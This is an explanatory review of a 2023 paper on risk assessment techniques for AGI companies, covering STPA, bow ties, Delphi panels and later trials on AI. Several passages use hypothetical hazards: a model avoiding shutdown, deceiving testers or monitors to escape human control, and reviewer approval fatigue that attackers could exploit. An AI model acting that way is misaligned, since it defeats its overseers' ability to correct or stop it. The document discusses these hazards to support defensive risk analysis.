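# Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review of risk assessment techniques for AGI companies

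## What the 2023 review set out to do and how it chose ten techniques

Risk assessment is the part of risk management in which an organisation works out what could go wrong, how it might happen and how likely it is, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories have long practised it and developed many techniques. In July 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from such fields that the companies building the most advanced AI could adopt. They recommended ten, but warned that these would not be enough.

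Koessler and Schuett define an AGI company as one with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo humans across a broad range of mental work. They give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. The review deals with catastrophic risk, which they define loosely as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, severe disruption of the global order, or human extinction. A risk source is anything that gives rise to a risk, alone or in combination with others. If the risk is that an AI system takes control from humans, one source might be the system's ability to deceive the people testing it.

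Koessler and Schuett take their risk assessment process from ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) that splits the process into identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification means finding risks and their sources. Analysis means working out causes, consequences and likelihood. Evaluation means deciding whether a risk is acceptable or whether the organisation has to reduce it. Reducing the risk is a separate stage called risk treatment, which the review mostly does not cover.

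### The gap the authors saw

By mid-2023, few people in the field disputed that AI companies should assess risks. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate statements about what these companies should do, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Fifty of the 51 (98%) agreed that companies should conduct a thorough risk assessment before deploying a powerful model, and one was neutral. Forty-eight (94%) agreed that companies should do so before training one, and three disagreed.

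These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Schuett's survey team chose people partly for their availability and concedes that it probably favoured experts it already knew. Twenty-five of the 51 experts worked at AGI companies. The team also suspects that abstract wording raised agreement, since the statements left open how companies should carry out each practice.

Experts in the same survey wanted risk assessment, but a fair number of them were probably unfamiliar with the standard tools for it, so a review of techniques might help. When Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, with ISO 31000 as one of two examples, 13 of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement, and only 57% agreed. The team suspects that many respondents did not know the frameworks.

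The literature had a similar gap. Koessler and Schuett found international frameworks that lacked concrete detail and did not specifically address catastrophic risk, papers that invented new tests for AI, and papers that applied a single established technique. Only one academic work, a 2017 chapter by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, had reviewed several established techniques. Koessler and Schuett fault it for considering only takeover by a single superintelligent system, for addressing decision-makers in general rather than companies, and for not explaining how it chose its techniques.

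Koessler and Schuett reviewed only existing, general techniques. This excluded model evaluations, which test whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities or propensities, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They expected risk professionals in other industries to find the resulting list obvious, and saw that as an advantage.

### From more than 100 techniques to ten

Koessler and Schuett started with the list in IEC 31010:2019, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2019) that summarises risk assessment techniques and gives guidance on choosing among them. They added to it by reading textbooks and international agencies' guidelines from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and by consulting risk management experts. This turned up more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

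They then excluded techniques on four grounds. First, they dropped techniques that measure only harm to the business, because catastrophic risks fall on society as a whole. This excluded value at risk, which measures how much a holder of financial assets might lose over a set period in normal market conditions. Second, they dropped techniques that neglect rare extreme events, again including value at risk, because most researchers think of AI catastrophe as improbable but enormous in its effects.

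The other two grounds for exclusion were a focus on routine human tasks and a focus on hardware. Koessler and Schuett left out techniques from older industries that aim to make people perform routine tasks reliably, such as human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance of error at each step of an activity. They saw no routine task at an AGI company that an employee could get wrong with catastrophic results. They also left out many techniques for assessing hardware, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which analysts divide a system into elements and examine how each could fail. They assumed that hardware failures matter much less for AI catastrophe, and they doubted that these techniques could handle risks as complex as those from AI.

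Among the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett gave priority to those that can examine interactions between events, because they see catastrophic AI risk as a complex mix of technical, economic, political and social factors. This is why they included system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the only one of the ten that IEC does not list. Because of this complexity, they also favoured techniques that combine the views of people with different knowledge. They favoured forward-looking techniques because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. They preferred qualitative techniques because they thought the likelihood of such events was especially hard to quantify, but they kept a few quantitative ones because numbers make concerns concrete and comparable. They chose one technique to represent each group of closely similar ones.

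The table lists the ten techniques and the grade each received. A control is a measure that makes an undesired event less likely or less harmful.

| Technique | In brief | Step | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorting known risks into categories, which can expose gaps | Identification | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Developing possible futures and checking each for risks | Identification | Recommended |
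| Fishbone method | Tracing a risk back to its sources by asking "why?" repeatedly | Identification | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collecting expert forecasts anonymously over several rounds | Analysis | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Drawing how events influence one another | Analysis | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Setting out the causes, consequences and controls of one event | Analysis | Recommended |
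| Cross-impact analysis | Estimating how each event changes the likelihood of others | Analysis | Encouraged |
| STPA | Looking for ways in which a whole system of controls can fail | Analysis | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Ranking risks, usually by consequence and likelihood | Evaluation | Strongly recommended |
| Checklists | Answering set questions before recurring decisions | Evaluation | Encouraged |

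The grouping of techniques by step is approximate. IEC puts checklists under identifying risk and the risk matrix under recording and reporting, and Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that some techniques belong to more than one step.

Koessler and Schuett considered fault trees and event trees as stand-alone techniques but excluded them from the ten, because they are hardware tools that may be too simple for this subject. A fault tree works backward from an undesired event to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and an event tree works forward from a starting event through yes-or-no branches. Both are still used as parts of other techniques. An event tree can help to build scenarios, and a bow tie diagram has a fault tree on its left side and an event tree on its right.

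### How far the method explains the result

In the review's appendix, Koessler and Schuett explain why they left out 35 entries. By a count of those reasons, only 15 rest on one of the four grounds for exclusion. They left out the other 20 for different reasons, most often because an entry resembled something already on the list. For instance, they chose cross-impact analysis over Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with probabilities that depend on other events. The ten selected techniques and 35 rejected entries add up to 45, about half of what the search found, and the authors give no individual reasons for leaving out the rest.

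The grades are even harder to reconstruct, because Koessler and Schuett state no scoring rule. Effort explains some of the pattern. Cross-impact analysis and STPA are the most complex of the ten techniques and received the weakest grade. But the Delphi technique and the creation of typologies and taxonomies both received the strongest grade, although a Delphi exercise can take months and Koessler and Schuett call creating typologies and taxonomies very time-consuming. The grades look like overall judgements of benefit against effort. That is reasonable in such a review, but other reviewers could grade the same ten differently, and a reader could not tell who was right.

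Koessler and Schuett ran no trial of the techniques, though one would have helped. They cite outside studies where they can, including some on the accuracy of Delphi forecasts, but most of their examples of use inside an AGI company are suggestions. They also had little information about existing practice. They assume that some companies already used some of the techniques, and they found no public information on whether any company kept a typology of catastrophic risks.

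The clearest inconsistency is in the treatment of Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs. Koessler and Schuett exclude it for neglecting low-probability risks, yet they include cross-impact analysis, which usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation to check whether the experts' estimates are consistent. They note the overlap in the appendix, and they repeat the warning that extreme outcomes may be overlooked when they discuss cross-impact analysis. Still, it is odd to exclude one technique for this weakness and include another that can have the same weakness.

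The objection to Monte Carlo simulation is partly about sample size. An outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs, but it should appear about 100 times in a million runs. Extra runs cannot correct a bad guess at the inputs, but that problem affects any technique that takes its probabilities from experts, including the Delphi technique, which received the top grade.

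### What the authors concede

Koessler and Schuett name four limitations of their review. It treats catastrophic risks separately from other risks, although the two are connected. For example, a company in financial difficulty may be tempted to cut its safety work. The review covers only techniques from other fields, and they expect that AI will also need purpose-built ones. It leaves out many techniques that seemed less relevant in 2023 but might become relevant later. Its suggestions are also fairly general, so each company would have to adapt them.

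Of these, the need for purpose-built techniques matters most for anyone thinking of using the list. Koessler and Schuett say companies should also run model evaluations for dangerous capabilities and propensities. The ten techniques organise what people already know or believe, and none involves testing a model to find out what it can do.

### Whether two of the exclusions still hold in 2026

Koessler and Schuett excluded two kinds of techniques only conditionally. They would reconsider techniques for routine human work if, for example, employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system. They would reconsider hardware techniques if hardware-enabled mechanisms came into use, if one AI system had to keep another in check, or if AI became part of critical infrastructure.

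The case for reconsidering the review's exclusion of routine human work is now fairly good. Companies deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and often rely on a person to approve what the agent does. People who face many confirmation prompts start to approve without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity see this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, so a company can measure the burden on reviewers and plan for it. *AI Agents Push Humans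 Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes remedies that include rotating people between tasks and making sure that nobody who oversees an agent benefits from approving its output. These remedies are meant to keep people reliable at repetitive work, which the review set aside.

There are two arguments against simply adding human reliability analysis to the list. First, most of this evidence concerns agents in ordinary use, where a careless approval is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whereas Koessler and Schuett's example was oversight of a dangerous system. Second, the technique works best where data on human error exist, and figures on how much people review are not error rates. Error rates from ordinary use might mislead anyway, because Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that deliberately wear reviewers down, according to the *Singapore Consensus*.

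Less has changed in hardware. US policymakers increasingly favour methods for verifying where AI chips are, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), and the proposed Chip Security Act would require some such mechanism on exported chips. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that periodic on-site audits could satisfy this requirement without new hardware. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence legislation, and its feasibility was in dispute. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a congressman said Nvidia representatives had privately called the measures feasible, while the chip industry's association had called them potentially infeasible. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so a failed tracker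 would leave a chip in the wrong country, which is not the kind of catastrophe the review addresses.

Koessler and Schuett excluded hardware-era techniques partly because they might be too simple for AI. Researchers have nonetheless returned to these techniques, for reasons largely unrelated to hardware. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adapts fault trees, event trees and failure modes and effects analysis to AI scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop of 22 experts, finds that established probabilistic methods have limited utility for the most advanced AI systems. Experts have not settled whether such techniques are too simple for AI.

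## Finding risks and mapping their causes and controls

Before a company can judge how likely a catastrophe is, it has to know which catastrophes to consider, what could cause them and what controls could prevent them. Six of the ten techniques help with this.

### Finding risks and their sources

In a scenario analysis, participants choose a few driving forces, meaning events or trends that could shape the future, and combine their possible outcomes in every consistent way. Two forces with two possible outcomes each give a two-by-two matrix. Koessler and Schuett take an example from the energy industry, where natural gas development may be favourable or unfavourable and the government may direct the industry or leave it alone. Participants then write a story of how each of the four futures could come about and discuss which risks that future would create or worsen.

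An AI company could imagine futures that differ in two forces Koessler and Schuett mention, how openly models are released and how strictly they are regulated. If release were open and regulation weak, one obvious risk would be misuse by people whose access nobody can cut off. The company can also start from an emergency, such as a leaked model, and work out what harm might follow.

The method gives no guidance on which forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. There is also little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true, so a company should not use them as forecasts. If all four futures lead to the same list of risks, the group has probably chosen forces that make little difference to safety.

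Typologies and taxonomies both sort known risks, but typologies are based on concepts and taxonomies on data. Biological laboratories, for example, use a taxonomy that groups viruses by genome, structure and method of replication. Koessler and Schuett think typologies suit catastrophic risks from AI, for which there are no data, while taxonomies suit risk sources, for which some data exist.

Sorting risks into categories can expose gaps. Koessler and Schuett describe a grid in which Google DeepMind researchers sorted published accounts of how misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, could lead to an existential catastrophe. The grid crossed three technical sources of misalignment with two paths to catastrophe: power-seeking by a misaligned system and the interaction of several systems. Two of the six cells were empty. Further work is needed to tell whether an empty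 cell marks a neglected risk or a combination that cannot happen.

The main drawback of risk taxonomies is the work involved. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors, and even a large effort will miss some risks. Koessler and Schuett therefore want companies to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risks and several taxonomies for each risk source, and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months. A review is overdue if companies keep classifying new incidents as "other".

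In the fishbone method, a group writes an undesired event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment or management. Within each category, participants ask "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett suggest using the method before testing a model, to ask how the model might avoid being shut down. One cause might be that nobody is watching while researchers change shifts.

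A more everyday example is a user who gets around a model's rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. Koessler and Schuett use this example for bow tie analysis, but a fishbone diagram can also map its causes. A user might open multiple accounts, steal other customers' keys (the codes that identify an account), or use one key on several devices at once. The group would then ask why each of these is possible, which can lead from technical causes to organisational ones. Perhaps one person can open many accounts because sign-up requires only an email address, and perhaps sign-up is that easy because managers reward growth in user numbers.

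If the group misses a category, it also misses the causes in it. For example, a diagram that covers only user behaviour would leave out an employee raising a limit by mistake. The exercise may also just organise what everybody already knew. If no answer surprises anyone, the group may need people with different knowledge.

### Interactions that a fishbone misses

Causal mapping can show how causes affect one another, which a fishbone diagram cannot do because all its lines run toward the head. Participants brainstorm events related to an issue, cluster similar ones, and draw arrows to show which events influence which. They then look for central events and feedback loops.

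In the rate-limit example, a map might contain this loop. The company notices abuse and lowers its limits. Some honest customers can no longer finish their work, so they open second accounts. The company counts these accounts as more abuse and lowers the limits again. A fishbone would list multiple accounts as a cause but not show that the company's response was producing them.

Koessler and Schuett recommend causal mapping especially for studying competition between AI companies and how one dangerous capability might enable another. They also reproduce a map of AI regulation with a loop in which ineffective regulation reduces support for new regulation.

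Causal maps usually do not show how likely any event is, and leading a group through the exercise takes some skill. A map can also grow until nearly everything points to everything else. It then no longer helps the group decide where to intervene, and the group should narrow the issue.

### Adding the controls

In a bow tie analysis, analysts put the undesired event in the centre of a diagram, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They place preventive controls between the causes and the event, and reactive controls between the event and its consequences. The table shows Koessler and Schuett's version of the rate-limit example.

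| Part of the diagram | Content |
|---|---|
| Causes (left) | Multiple accounts; stolen keys; one key shared across devices |
| Preventive controls (left) | Authentication; limits per internet address; a cap on devices per key |
| Undesired event (centre) | A user bypasses the rate limits |
| Consequence (right) | The user trains another model on a large number of outputs |
| Reactive controls (right) | Automatic alerts for unusual use; human review of use cases; suspension of accounts |

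The diagram becomes useful when analysts draw each control on the line it is meant to block. A cap on devices per key would hinder sharing but not the use of multiple accounts. A limit per internet address would slow someone who runs many accounts from one place, but not someone who spreads them over many addresses. On the right side of the diagram, alerts, review and suspension may stop further copying, but they cannot recover outputs the user already has. If fairly few outputs are enough to train the other model, the company should put most of its effort into the controls on the left.

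A bow tie's main weakness is that it treats each chain of events separately. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of attempts. If the misses are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three controls rely on the same usage log, and the log is down 5% of the time, at least 5% of attempts get through, or about 50 times as many. A basic bow tie shows three controls in a row in both cases.

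More detailed bow ties also list escalation factors, which are conditions that make a control fail. Analysts could write "usage log is down" beside each control, but they would still have to notice that it is the same log each time. A diagram with several controls on every line can therefore mislead if nobody has checked whether the controls work and what they have in common. Koessler and Schuett add that companies need to protect some of these diagrams, because an attacker could learn from them.

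### How STPA works

STPA starts from the idea that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. Koessler and Schuett explain it with an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the technique's inventors. The analysis has five steps:

1. **Losses.** Analysts list the outcomes they want to prevent, such as deaths, injuries or damage to the plane.
2. **Hazards.** They list states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as the plane leaving its designated runway. Each hazard, turned around, gives a constraint: the plane must stay on that runway.
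3. **Control structure.** They draw who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. The flight crew, the automatic brake and the hydraulic controller together control the hydraulics, which act on the wheels.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, they ask whether a hazard could arise because a controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong situation, mistimes it, or continues it for too long or too short a time. In one such case, the automatic brake is braking too little or not at all during landing, and the crew does not brake by hand.
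5. **Causes.** They ask why this could happen. Wheel-speed signals may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, which could give two controllers a false picture of the situation.

A bow tie tends to hide shared problems like that last cause, where one misleading signal can cause two controllers to fail at once. In the rate-limit example, the security team might suspend an account too late, which would be an unsafe control action. This could happen because alerts reach the team only once a day, even though the alert system, the team and the suspension tool all work as intended.

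Koessler and Schuett think STPA would help AI companies most with controlling a dangerous model, and less with giving a model the right goals. Before training a new model, a company could define the system as the model, the hardware and software used to train it, and the people involved. The loss would be that the model escapes human control, and one hazard would be that it avoids shutdown. Analysts would then ask, for example, whether the model could deceive the people or automated monitors meant to trigger a shutdown.

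STPA is complicated, takes time to learn and has no standard procedure, so Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with bow ties and use STPA for the more complex issues. An STPA analysis has gone wrong if it produces a long table of unsafe control actions that nobody turns into safety requirements.

### More causes or different ones

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, the inventors of STPA, write in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that it has been compared many times with older methods, including fault trees and event trees. In every comparison, they say, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. Koessler and Schuett report this claim but also cite a textbook by Rausand and Haugen, according to which the advantage is still contested. STPA may lead analysts to different causes rather than additional ones.

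If Leveson and Thomas are right, a company with the resources to use STPA could drop the older methods. But if STPA only leads analysts to different causes, a company that dropped the older methods would miss some.

The best independent evidence among the comparisons discussed here comes from Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). In it, 21 students applied STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. They found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

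The experiment supports the claim that analysts find more with STPA, at least for software and beginners. It does not test whether they find everything the older methods would, because a longer list can still omit items from a shorter one. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the standard aviation process on a wheel brake system. Using STPA, Leveson's team found hazards that the standard process had missed, particularly those related to software, human factors and operations. But Leveson invented STPA, and her team's comparison also mainly shows that it finds additional hazards. For now, Koessler and Schuett's advice to use STPA alongside other techniques is the safer choice.

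### Why the analysis should cover organisations

STPA belongs to a tradition called system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies this view to AI and argues that a reliable model is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do grave harm if its owner wants to persecute people. An AI weather forecast for pilots can be wrong without endangering anyone, because pilots also get live measurements and are trained for sudden changes. An analysis therefore has to include users, work instructions and the organisation around the model.

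Dobbe's examples are good evidence that tests of a model alone cannot establish safety, but such tests are still just as important. Someone who draws a control structure for an AI company still needs to know whether the model can deceive its monitors, and they can't learn that from the drawing.

### Trials of STPA on AI systems

In an early trial, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems: a model in the Netherlands that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system in Canada that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The sources varied by case. For the sepsis model, the lead author had a preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. The insulin case involved monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the image case involved eight interviews and a workshop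 with 15 participants.

Rismani and colleagues kept the steps of STPA but had to adapt them, and they published the result as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They widened the losses to include harms such as loss of privacy. They also allowed an AI system to change roles. For example, the sepsis model is only an aid if doctors may ignore it, but it partly controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to follow it. Finally, they added causes that arise when a model's abilities change faster than its safeguards.

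Their finding about the sepsis model illustrates Dobbe's argument. The model could show acceptable accuracy when tested alone, yet a doctor who misunderstands an alert could still order the wrong test or make the wrong diagnosis. In the image case, they found no feedback between the people who had created the dataset and the people who built the model. The evidence is limited because one person carried out most of the analysis, Dobbe is a co-author, and none of the three systems was an AI agent. The team tried the guideline with students in a graduate course, which helped them improve it but did not show that it prevents harm.

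Later work moved closer to the risks Koessler and Schuett had in mind. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, identified organisational and human causes of harm in a scenario at an AI company, but did not claim that other systematic methods would have missed them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts for each part of a simple control loop to help analysts think of ways people could lose control of an AI system. They did not fully cover systems that have several agents or modify their own training, and left open whether the approach would work for AGI.

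In the most relevant trial so far, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with two related methods. They worked from public documents to model a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally, with human review, monitoring and other safeguards already in place.

With STPA, they found cases in which the safety team orders the shutdown of an agent too late. The team may recognise the danger but be held up by a slow decision process, or the warning may not reach them in time. A separate reading of published safety frameworks found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that someone may have that authority without the public knowing.

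The third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is used to study how ordinary variations in work can add up to a hazard. Using it revealed a gradual version of the shared failure described above. The same company policies shape how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code and how monitors set their alerts. Under pressure to work faster, staff may grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything and leave review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Several safeguards then weaken together, although no single one has failed. This finding came from FRAM, so it is not evidence for STPA, and a company using only STPA might have missed it.

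Carlucci and colleagues decided against bow ties because they focus on failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They cite Koessler and Schuett for setting aside bow ties and several other techniques, although Koessler and Schuett had recommended bow ties more strongly than STPA. The objection is reasonable for gradual change but weaker for events such as a stolen key, where the trigger is clear and a bow tie is much quicker to draw.

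Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of their hazards occur in a real company or rank them, because that would require internal data. They expect other analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards. These trials show that analysts can use STPA on AI and get plausible results, but none compared it with a bow tie on the same AI system, so they don't show that STPA is worth the extra effort.

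AI assistance may reduce that effort. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model propose causes for each unsafe control action, but warn that this can skew which causes analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its validation errors.

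## Estimating likelihood and judging whether a risk is acceptable

Once a company knows its risks and their causes, it has to estimate how likely each risk is and decide whether that risk is acceptable. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the estimates have to come largely from expert judgement. Koessler and Schuett recommend two ways of collecting that judgement, the Delphi technique and cross-impact analysis.

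### The Delphi technique

The research organisation RAND developed the Delphi technique in the late 1940s. A company that uses it sends the same questions to a panel of experts, anywhere from a handful to more than a hundred. The experts answer separately and give their reasons. The company circulates the answers and reasons without names, and each expert may then revise their answers. The process stops when the experts agree or stop changing their answers, usually after two to four rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the others.

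Koessler and Schuett suggest using the technique before training a model, to estimate which dangerous capabilities might appear given the planned data and computing power. A company could also use it before a release, to estimate how competitors would react. OpenAI asked professional forecasters about this before it launched GPT-4, and they predicted that delaying the launch would ease competitive pressure. Koessler and Schuett advise hiring outside forecasters with a strong record. But they often need confidential information, and a company may not trust them with its most sensitive material even under a non-disclosure agreement.

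In an invented example, five experts estimate in two rounds the chance that a planned model will learn to deceive its testers. They first answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, which gives a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. After reading each other's reasons, they answer 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 30%, which gives a median of 12% and a mean of 14%.

The gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 58 percentage points to 25, so the experts agree more, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. If the expert who said 60% had spotted a real flaw in the training plan and backed down because nobody else had seen it, the second round is worse than the first. The choice of average also matters, because the median rose between the rounds while the mean fell.

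### How accurate Delphi forecasts have been

Rowe and Wright's 1999 review of earlier experiments, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi panels beat a plain statistical average of individual judgements in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Koessler and Schuett report both advantages but leave out the review's finding that there was no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured group methods. The results therefore support using some structured method, but not choosing Delphi over the others.

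Most of these experiments also differed from a real Delphi exercise, for example in how much the participants knew and what feedback they received. Rowe and Wright think a well-run panel might do better than the laboratory versions.

There is much less evidence on long-range forecasts. Koessler and Schuett found only one study, by Parente and Anderson-Parente, of a 30-year forecast about the mental health profession in the United States. The panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur, and its timing for those was accurate to within about one to five years. The review does not mention a similar study, *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019). Fifty professionals had judged 31 scenarios in 1987, and about 80% of their predictions of whether a scenario would occur were right. They tended to err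 by predicting things that did not happen.

A score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the scenarios came true. If 25 of the 31 did, someone who predicted all 31 would have scored about 81%. Both studies also asked people about the future of their own profession, where trends were already visible. Unprecedented events are harder to predict, and Koessler and Schuett warn companies not to take Delphi results at face value.

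Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that a panel's estimate improves only if the members furthest from the truth change their answers more than those closest to it. The technique can fail because panellists may instead follow the majority, or treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Bolger and Wright recommend collecting detailed reasoning and feeding it back to the panel, so that members have something better than the majority view to go by. In the example above, the company should at least record why one expert began at 60% and what changed that expert's mind.

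A panel can share a mistake even without social pressure. If most members guess too high, their average will be too high as well. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that the apparent agreement may make people more confident in that average. In their experiment, group size affected how likely people were to change their opinions but not how much those opinions improved.

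### A large panel on AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts estimated severity only in areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 experts responded for each risk. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once assuming that current practices continued and once assuming that governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective measures.

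If current practices continued, the average estimated probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, and it fell to about 12% with the practical measures. With those measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. This threshold is much lower than Koessler and Schuett's, so 21.5% is not an estimate of the risk they had in mind. The 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

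The group's estimates may have been too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose people for their knowledge of AI risk, not for a record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those were for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths, so we can't tell from comparing the two sets of figures which group is better calibrated.

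The ranking is not very firm either. The five risks with the highest expected severity were nearly tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the figure a company would most want.

One response is to ask narrower questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. Experts estimate these parts separately, and a simulation combines them. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts took part in two rounds, giving a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. An outsider can challenge one of these parts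 more easily than a single figure for catastrophe, but the work takes skilled people weeks or months.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) would avoid that drawback by using language models for every role, including the mediator, and giving each panellist a different persona. This makes it easy to repeat an exercise with one input changed. But personas that run on the same model may share its errors, and averaging their estimates would not remove them.

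### Cross-impact analysis

A Delphi panel usually considers events one at a time. In a cross-impact analysis, experts also estimate how likely each event would be if each of the others happened. The company puts the answers in a matrix with every event on both axes. With ten events, each expert has to estimate ten basic probabilities and 90 conditional ones.

Software then checks whether the estimates are consistent. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that a new AI company will enter the market this year, and an 80% chance that an existing rival will release a new model if that happens. Those figures imply at least a 40% chance of the rival's release. If the expert has put the overall chance of that release at 30%, one of the numbers has to change.

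Once the matrix is consistent, the software can simulate many futures and show which combinations of events are most likely. Analysts can also change one estimate to see how much the others change. An AI company could use this to study how its own release might affect competitors' launches and funding. Koessler and Schuett cite a study by Kilian and colleagues that used this method to derive four groups of AI futures, ranging from slow progress among isolated nations to fast, centralised progress that begins outside the West.

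Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy. Consistent estimates are useful, but they can still be wrong. The exercise can also take several months, so their weakest grade, "encouraged", seems right. They sensibly suggest that a company start with its own experts and existing software before paying for anything larger.

### Checklists for routine decisions

For small, frequent decisions, Koessler and Schuett suggest checklists. For example, a researcher who wants to publish a paper might have to say whether it could help people misuse AI or speed up competition between companies. The checklist can include a rule, such as consulting management if the answer to a certain question is yes, or a risk team can review the completed checklists. This lets a company examine far more decisions than one central team could, including many that seem harmless alone but together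 add up to a larger risk.

Staff may see checklists as a burden and ignore them or fill them in without thinking. The person answering often wants the project to go ahead, and "no risk" is usually the quickest answer. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep checklists short, explain their purpose and monitor whether people use them properly. If nearly every checklist comes back with the same answers, the company should check a few of those projects itself.

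A checklist can also miss risks its designers did not think of. Open questions help, but they take longer to answer and require more knowledge. Checklists are therefore poorly suited to a decision as unusual and important as whether to train a much more capable model.

### Risk matrices and their critics

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other, usually with three to five bands on each. Each cell has a priority level, and a company can set a rule for each level, such as always reducing risks in the top one. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the technique because it is easy to use, makes priorities visible to managers and auditors, and lets a company compare different types of risk.

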